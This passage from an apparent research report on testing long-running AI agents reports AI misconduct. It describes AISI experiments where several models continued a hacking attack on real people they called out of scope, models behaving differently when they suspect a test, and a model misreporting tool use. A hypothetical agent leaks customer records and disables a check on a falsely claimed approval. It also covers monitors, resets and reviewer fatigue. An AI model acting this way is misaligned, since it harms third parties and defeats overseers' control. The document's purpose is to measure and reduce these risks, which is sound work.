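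The researchers also questioned the models at the same saved point. When the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its rate of attack did not fall. Of the seven models in the main comparison, Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the other six frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

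The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most a slight one in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Either way, testing a model only by asking what it should do could greatly overestimate its safety.

Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the run went on. In the 25 continuations with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the developer after every turn. The model increasingly said that the developer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task, and it gave more invalid reasons for these claims. It had not learned anything that justified the change. Another model reviewed the agent's observations and judged that in 18 of the 25 runs the new evidence pointed against any connection between the developer and the exercise, and that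 in one run it pointed towards a connection.

A test that asked the question only once, at the start, would have missed this change. The result is one of the few direct measurements of a model's judgement getting worse within a run, but the decline could be due to either the length of the run or the agent's progress into the attack, since both increased with each turn. Asking the same question during 50 turns of harmless work, starting from the same point, would show which was responsible.

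Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results from the resumed run because it suspected it was in a simulation so often that they could not trust the conclusions. A model that attacks because it has correctly recognised a simulation might not attack real people.

### A hundred invented starting points

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with an invented compaction summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started as if partway through a long run. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

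| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
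| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both made no attempts, but the two results are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attempt an easier one. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it had to stop early in 153 of its 200 runs. AISI ran this evaluation without compaction, and those runs filled the model's context of one million tokens.

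GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the others. This makes its 32 percent hard to interpret, though the attacks still broke the limits of its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another round of AISI's tests, in which clearer limits greatly reduced misbehavior. The model misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

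Invented summaries let testers study situations late in a run without first running the agent for hours. But they limit the test to situations that somebody thought of, and the agent has none of the files, habits or half-finished work that a real run would have left behind.

### Replaying ordinary use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model from points in real conversations. They took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations to see how accurate their forecasts had been. They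 analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. In the worst error for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high.

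For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But the simulation was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases involving prohibited content, compared with 7 of 13 using OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

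Starting from real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional evaluations.

OpenAI does not expect the method to work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That rate is low for a chat product, but long runs contain many messages. A failure at exactly that rate would have a 2.5 percent chance of occurring at least once in a run of 5,000 messages, if the rate were constant. A company with a thousand such runs should expect about 25 failures.

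The simulation also regenerates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. That result is reasonable for chat, but it is little evidence about agents whose mistakes build up over hours.

### Extending the simulation to agents

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 programming trajectories from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

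To measure realism, they showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. A score of 50 percent would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had them all. In OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated one 42 and 42.6 percent of the time. A stronger judge may notice more differences, so a score near 50 percent shows only that the particular judge used could not tell them apart.

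At least one of these forecasts was roughly accurate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the simulation predicted increases over GPT-5.5 in severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When staff began using the model, monitoring found increases of similar size.

OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found severe misbehaviour in 34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness (a suspicion that it was being tested) in 9.6 percent of trajectories, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe cases. This is good evidence about the models' relative rates of severe misbehaviour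 within a single turn, which can include many commands, but the simulation did not follow the agents through the rest of a long assignment.

### Estimating rare failures in stages

Saved points could also make it possible to estimate failures that are far too rare to see in complete runs. Multilevel splitting does this by dividing the path to a rare event into stages that are each much more likely. For a leak of customer records, the stages might be that the agent gains access to the database (*A*), copies the records to a place from which it can send them (*B*), and gets them past the safeguards (*C*). The probability of a leak is then

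P(leak) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

If each of the three probabilities is 1 percent, the result is one in a million.

Testers would begin with 1,000 runs and save the roughly 10 that reach *A*. They would resume those 10 about 100 times each, save the roughly 10 continuations that reach *B*, and do the same for *C*. That takes 3,000 starts, most of which cover only part of a run. With 3,000 complete runs instead, they would have only a 0.3 percent chance of seeing a leak. The estimate from splitting would be rough but still very informative for a one-in-a-million risk. Its typical error would be around 55 percent from chance alone, and larger in practice because many continuations share a history.

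The stages don't have to be independent, because each probability reflects what happened earlier, as long as testers measure it from states that runs actually reached, in the proportions in which those states occurred. Suppose that in one of every 50 runs that reach *B*, the agent has learned when the reviewers are away. Those runs succeed half the time, and all others fail. The chance of success from *B* is therefore 1 percent, but testers who resume from a state they prepared themselves, in which the agent lacks this knowledge, will measure zero.

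Saving only a few states can cause the same error. With ten saved runs at *B*, there is only an 18 percent chance that any of them contains the crucial knowledge. In the other 82 percent of cases, the testers would estimate the risk as zero however many times they resumed the runs, so saving runs with different histories matters more here than resuming each one more often.

The calculation also requires every route to the harm to pass through the stages. If an agent can persuade a colleague to send the records, it never needs access to the database, so the calculation leaves out that route. Patient attackers are another problem because they may show no progress until the last moment. In a control evaluation, testers can get around this by having the red team report its progress through a channel the monitor can't see.

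Published tests of agents have used prepared stages without the full method. Phuong and colleagues (2024) started two versions of Gemini 1.0 from prepared states. Their tests are the source of the four-stage example that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analysed, with ten failures at every stage. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one try below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that such tests do not check whether prepared states resemble the ones agents reach on their own. They cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from stages can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

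Researchers have applied true multilevel splitting to language models, but apparently not yet to long agent runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used it to estimate how often small models would produce a particular word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This version works on the numbers inside the model, repeatedly discarding the cases furthest from the target, copying the rest and varying the copies slightly. Multilevel splitting is unbiased in principle, but this version relies on an approximate description of which internal states are normal, and the estimate is only as good as that description.

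*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a different method, importance sampling. It draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then reduces each failure's weight according to how much more likely the alteration made it. The method estimates the risk from one fixed prompt, which could be an agent's context at hour 90. Evaluators might therefore use splitting to reach late states and importance sampling to estimate the risk from each.

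### Old histories, simulated tools and missing late states

A new model usually has no long runs of its own, so testers resume runs that an older model began. In AISI's investigation, the other models had to take over an attack that Mythos 5 had prepared. A model might continue such an attack even if it would never have started one. A more capable model might also have reached a more dangerous position by hour 90 than its predecessor did.

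In OpenAI's chat tests, using an older model's conversations mattered less than the quality of the simulation. Williams and colleagues resumed GPT-5.4 from both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's, and calculated that the largest error from using the older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error could be larger for agents, because an agent produces most of its own history, while users write half of every chat. For GPT-5.6 Sol's agent tests, OpenAI used trajectories from both GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of the new model, which should have reduced the problem. Testers could also run the new model through the whole assignment a few times and check whether saved points from those runs give similar results to the inherited ones.

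Simulated tools cause the most trouble when the new model departs from the original path. If it runs the same command as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded answer, but if it opens a file the old model never opened, the simulator may have to guess the contents. A red team will probably cause the same problem by trying things that no honest agent did. According to a reply in a forum thread about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected changes to files can also make a model remark that it may be in a test. A badly restored saved point could produce such errors and changes, which is another reason to run real software where possible.

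Testers can start only from states that someone has saved. If the longest recorded run lasted 100 hours, they can resume it to reach hour 200, but that takes another 100 hours of running time, and they need several such runs to learn how much runs differ by hour 200. Companies with agents that already work for days could collect saved points from those runs, after removing private data. The collection would still contain few examples of the longest runs and of rare events within them. It would also contain no states from after a safeguard or a user stopped an agent, so to learn what would have happened next, testers would have to resume those runs themselves, in isolation.

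## Dividing deployment into bounded segments

If a company can't test what its agent would do at hour 200, it can end every run before then. It divides the work into segments, which are parts of a deployed run that each have a limit and end with a check or reset. The agent moving a web shop to a new payment system might work in 100 one-hour segments instead of one 100-hour run. If each segment is similar enough to a test episode, the safety estimate from short episodes may apply to it.

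### Limits and boundaries

A company can limit several things, but each limit leaves something else free to grow.

| Limit | What it controls | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | How many actions the agent takes | The effects of a single action, such as starting a program that runs for days |
| Tokens | How much the agent reads and writes | The work of programs that the agent started |
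| Clock time | How long the agent works before someone looks | The number of actions, if many agents work in parallel |
| Access | Which systems and records the agent can reach | What the agent learns and builds inside them |
| Memory | How much earlier text the agent can draw on | Files and other changes outside the context |

A limit can also depend on events. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each action so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

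At the end of a segment, the company can do one or more of the following:

- **Reset.** The software clears the agent's context, and may also restore its files or its machine. Anthropic distinguishes this from compaction, in which the same agent continues from a shortened history.
- **Review.** A person or a monitor checks the work before it continues.
- **Renewed permission.** The agent's access expires, and someone has to grant it again. If nobody answers the request, the agent stops.
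- **Handover to a fresh instance.** If the new instance uses the same model, this amounts to clearing the context. A different model brings different habits and blind spots.

New instructions alone may not redirect an agent that keeps its history. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to the opposite goal but left the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

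### When a short test transfers

A segment's starting state is everything it begins with, including the agent's context, files, access and running programs, and the situation outside the computer. Testers choose a set of starting states and run short episodes from them. The results transfer to the whole run under two conditions:

1. From any tested starting state, a segment fails with probability at most ε, whatever happened earlier in the run.
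2. A boundary produces an untested starting state with probability at most δ.

Suppose we count a run as spoiled once a segment has failed or a boundary has produced an untested state. Each segment, together with the boundary after it, adds at most ε + δ to the probability of a spoiled run. After *N* segments,

total risk ≤ *N*(ε + δ).

This holds even if failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. With *N* = 100, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 11 percent. Untested states account for 10 of the 11 percentage points. Most of these states might be harmless, but the tests give no evidence of that, so the bound counts them all as failures.

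The table shows how the bound changes if the company divides the same run differently or improves one of the two probabilities.

| Division of the run | ε | δ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long segments | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2% |
| 100 segments | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 11% |
| 1,000 short segments | 0.00001 | 0.001 | None (the sum exceeds 100%) |
| 100 segments, with a tenth of the failures from tested states | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 10.1% |
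| 100 segments, with a tenth of the untested states | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2% |

Dividing the run into more segments makes the bound worse unless shorter segments also make untested states rarer. Segments should therefore be about as long as the test episodes.

Dividing a run means the company no longer has to assume a constant hazard. It relies instead on a condition about starting states, which it can check at every boundary. This doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Testers would need about 30,000 clean segments to support the figure for ε with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,000 clean boundaries to support the figure for δ.

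An average failure rate is enough only if deployed segments start from the same mix of states as the tests. Suppose 1 in 100 tested segments starts with customer records in the project folder. Those segments each carry a 1 percent risk of failure and the others carry none, so the average risk is 0.01 percent. If customer records tend to accumulate during deployment, and half of all late segments start with them, the average risk per late segment is 0.5 percent, or 50 times the tested average.

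### What survives a reset

Resetting an agent between tasks makes safety much easier to reason about. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retain information, points out that designers then only need to consider one episode at a time. That reasoning fails if something from an earlier episode can shape or authorise what the agent does next. Carried state is whatever passes from one segment to the next, and clearing the context removes very little of it.

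| Carried state | Does clearing the context remove it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and code | No | Restoring an earlier copy, which also discards the work |
| The agent's notes | No | Deleting or rewriting them |
| A compaction summary | Only if the next instance starts without it | Starting again from the original assignment |
| Credentials | Not if the agent or its software stored them elsewhere | Expiry or revocation |
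| Running processes and scheduled jobs | No | Stopping them or replacing the machine |
| Messages to people and other agents | No | Nothing, though a correction may help |
| Changes to outside systems | No | Help from whoever runs those systems |

After its July incident, for example, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

Restarting a program has similar limits. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process and separates state by how long it lasts. Working memory disappears when the process ends. Environment variables, which are settings one process passes to the next, can survive a restart, and files remain until someone deletes them.

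Information that survives the end of a segment can influence the next agent only if it reaches that agent. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes stored information that software loads automatically from information the agent sees only if it opens a file or runs a search. A file the agent never reads may therefore have no effect on its decisions, but the file's contents can still leak.

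Summaries nearly always reach the next agent. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents build each new summary on the previous one, so information left out of one summary stays lost. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7 percent of coding sessions. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1 percent had about 33 or more.

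A summary can also add something false. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested agents on invented record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, with a ledger of each agent's permissions. Summaries described a nonexistent or withdrawn approval as valid in 0.1 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 1.3 percent for gpt-oss-20b. They contained an unsupported restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of cases, respectively. The true rates may be higher because AI models judged only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged.

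These rates give a rough idea of how large δ might be for small models. If false approvals occurred independently, a run with 99 boundaries would have about a 9 percent chance of at least one at the lower rate and a 73 percent chance at the higher. False approvals don't always cause harm. In Chu's replays from summaries with a false approval, the next agent took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs, compared with 7 of 120 when neutral filler replaced the false sentences. A later set of replays showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Testers can include such summaries among their starting states, so that false approvals count towards ε instead of δ.

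Repeating an old permission can lead an agent to treat it as still valid. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) used generated purchasing histories in which someone changed or revoked a permission. When nobody mentioned the old permission again, the agent's final memory wrongly authorised 4 of 756 unauthorised requests (0.5 percent). When two later messages restated it, the share rose to 17.5 percent.

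Agents often act on what a summary contains. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific summary entry. The developers of an agent called Hermes put a notice above each summary telling the agent to treat it as background, not as instructions.

### One project in ten segments

Suppose the web-shop company divides its project into ten segments. Each starts with an empty context, the project's files and a handover note from the previous segment.

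| Segment | What the agent does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the shop's code | Notes on how orders and payments connect |
| 2 | Uses one-day access to the customer database to build realistic tests | A copy of 5,000 customer records in the test folder |
| 3 | Connects the shop to the new payment provider | New code (the database access has expired, but the copy remains) |
| 4 | Switches off an address check that rejects old orders | A setting marked "temporary" |
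| 5 | Fixes a rounding error | A handover note that wrongly says the team approved switching off the check |
| 6 | Schedules the tests to run every night | A job that keeps running between segments |
| 7 | Adds refunds | Code that works only without the address check |
| 8 | Sends the test folder to the payment provider, whose staff want to reproduce a fault | Customer records on the provider's computers |
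| 9 | Notices the records and deletes them from the folder | The provider's copy |
| 10 | Switches the shop to the new system | A live shop without an address check |

No segment lasts longer than a test episode, but the customer records still leave the company in segment 8 because of a file from segment 2. The agent in segment 8 may have no information about what the folder contains. For the purposes of the bound, the run left the tested states at the end of segment 2, unless the testers had included a starting state with a folder of customer records.

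A reviewer who looks at everything that has changed since the project began would find both the records and the missing check. Segment 8 alone would look like a routine upload of test files. Comparing the folder at each segment boundary with a short list of what it is allowed to contain would take less work. A program could do this in seconds at the end of segment 2.

A hostile agent could deliberately use the same files and notes in one segment to prepare for harm in a later one. A red team that controls only one segment can't test this. The red team needs to control several segments in a row, or be allowed to choose the worst starting state a hostile agent could have prepared.

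The project's history also makes the agent more capable. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a form of compaction that shortens recent text by fixed rules and discards the previous compacted history each time. An agent that worked under this method while writing faster programs for graphics processors kept improving, from a 2.23-fold speed-up after 200 steps to 3.58-fold after 400. Its files remained and each stretch of work shaped the next, so limiting its context did not return it to its starting ability.

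### What boundaries cost

KC and Budathoki measured how much work a reset adds. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had a fresh agent take over. The new agent received either the files alone or the files with some record of the earlier work. These are the results when both agents used the same Qwen model:

| What the new agent received | Repairs completed | Median actions and observations |
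|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and notes with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 |
| Files and the full record | 52.5% | 41 |

Without notes, the new agent needed almost twice as many steps, largely to rediscover what the previous agent had done. The notes added only about 2,600 to 2,800 characters to a typical starting prompt. For this model, the gains in completed repairs from notes were not statistically significant. The experiment had no uninterrupted agent for comparison, so it shows the effect of losing notes but not the full effect of an interruption.

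Limiting the context can save money. When Nguyen and colleagues capped it at 16,000 tokens, the model Kimi K2.6 completed 61 percent of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 59 percent at full length, and the cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.19. A cap of 8,000 tokens reduced success to 50 percent. But in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 because a model rewrote the agent's memory after every step. Some agents also began checking the same results repeatedly. The difference suggests that frequent boundaries are expensive, especially if each requires another model call.

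Developers may have less reason to divide runs as models improve. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, although the resets added complexity, tokens and delay. It dropped them for Opus 4.5, which largely didn't do this. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing projects into "sprints" of one feature each. A company that wants boundaries for safety will therefore have to keep them even when they no longer improve the work.

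Checkpoints can save time when agents make many mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their errors. Checks at calculated points during a task reduced completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The saving should shrink as agents make fewer errors, because more of the checks will find nothing wrong.

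### How carefully people review

A review at a boundary helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

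Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might do better. But if reviewers caught untested states at the same 13.6 percent rate, the bound for 100 segments would fall only from 11 to 9.6 percent. A check that caught 89 percent of those states would lower it to 2.1 percent.

People are often aware that their attention slips. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. The researchers compare this with ordinary computer security, where people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly and often overlook or misunderstand the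 permissions that Android apps request.

Inattention has already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

More requests for review can even make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges 25 actions perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer checked every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when the software sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions for review. The result follows from an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, but the same problem is well known among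 security staff who handle large numbers of alerts.

Rules set in advance help with fatigue only if they allow or block actions without asking the user again. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40 percent. The rule-writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

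Reviewers may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections probably concern style or approach rather than danger, but reviewing a whole segment is still closer to reviewing a plan than to approving a command.

### Whether segmentation gives up the value of long work

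Long runs are useful largely because an agent can build on what it has learned. If a boundary removes all of that knowledge, the company loses much of the benefit, but if it removes too little, the short tests may not apply.

A compromise seems possible, because in the handover experiment a few hundred words of notes preserved much of the benefit of the full record. Fixed headings worked about as well as free text, and they make unexpected content easier to spot. At each boundary, a company could pass on the files and a short note with fixed headings, discard the rest, and reissue rules and permissions from its own records.

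Software has to enforce those permissions, because correcting the text an agent inherits is not reliable enough. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit prohibition in its summary. If the database rejects an expired password, a false approval in a note can't restore access.

Another design leaves most of the work undivided and restricts only high-risk access. The web-shop agent could spend 100 hours building the payment system with invented customer records. Moving the real records might then take three one-hour segments, each with a fresh agent, a fixed script and access that expires. With the earlier values of ε and δ, the bound for those segments is 0.33 percent instead of 11 percent. But the script is state carried over from the long phase, so δ will be this low only if someone tests or reviews it first.

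People seem comfortable with this kind of restriction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3 percent of respondents were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. A sandbox also reduces the need for review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code makes 84 percent fewer permission requests when it can act freely inside a sandbox. But sandboxes need maintenance because each new capability requires its own configuration, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

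A company could also pause a run only when something looks wrong. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model does this, and the user can let the work continue after a false alarm. Such pauses interrupt useful work less often than fixed boundaries do, although OpenAI had to tune the system to reduce unnecessary ones. But if the monitor misses a problem, the run continues beyond the tested length.

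Restricting access protects the customer records, but it doesn't prevent harm from the agent's work. A flaw in the payment code can cause losses long after the agent has stopped and its passwords have expired. To find it, the company has to review the finished code as a whole, because a hundred separate reviews, each covering an hour's changes, can easily miss a flaw that depends on lines from different segments.
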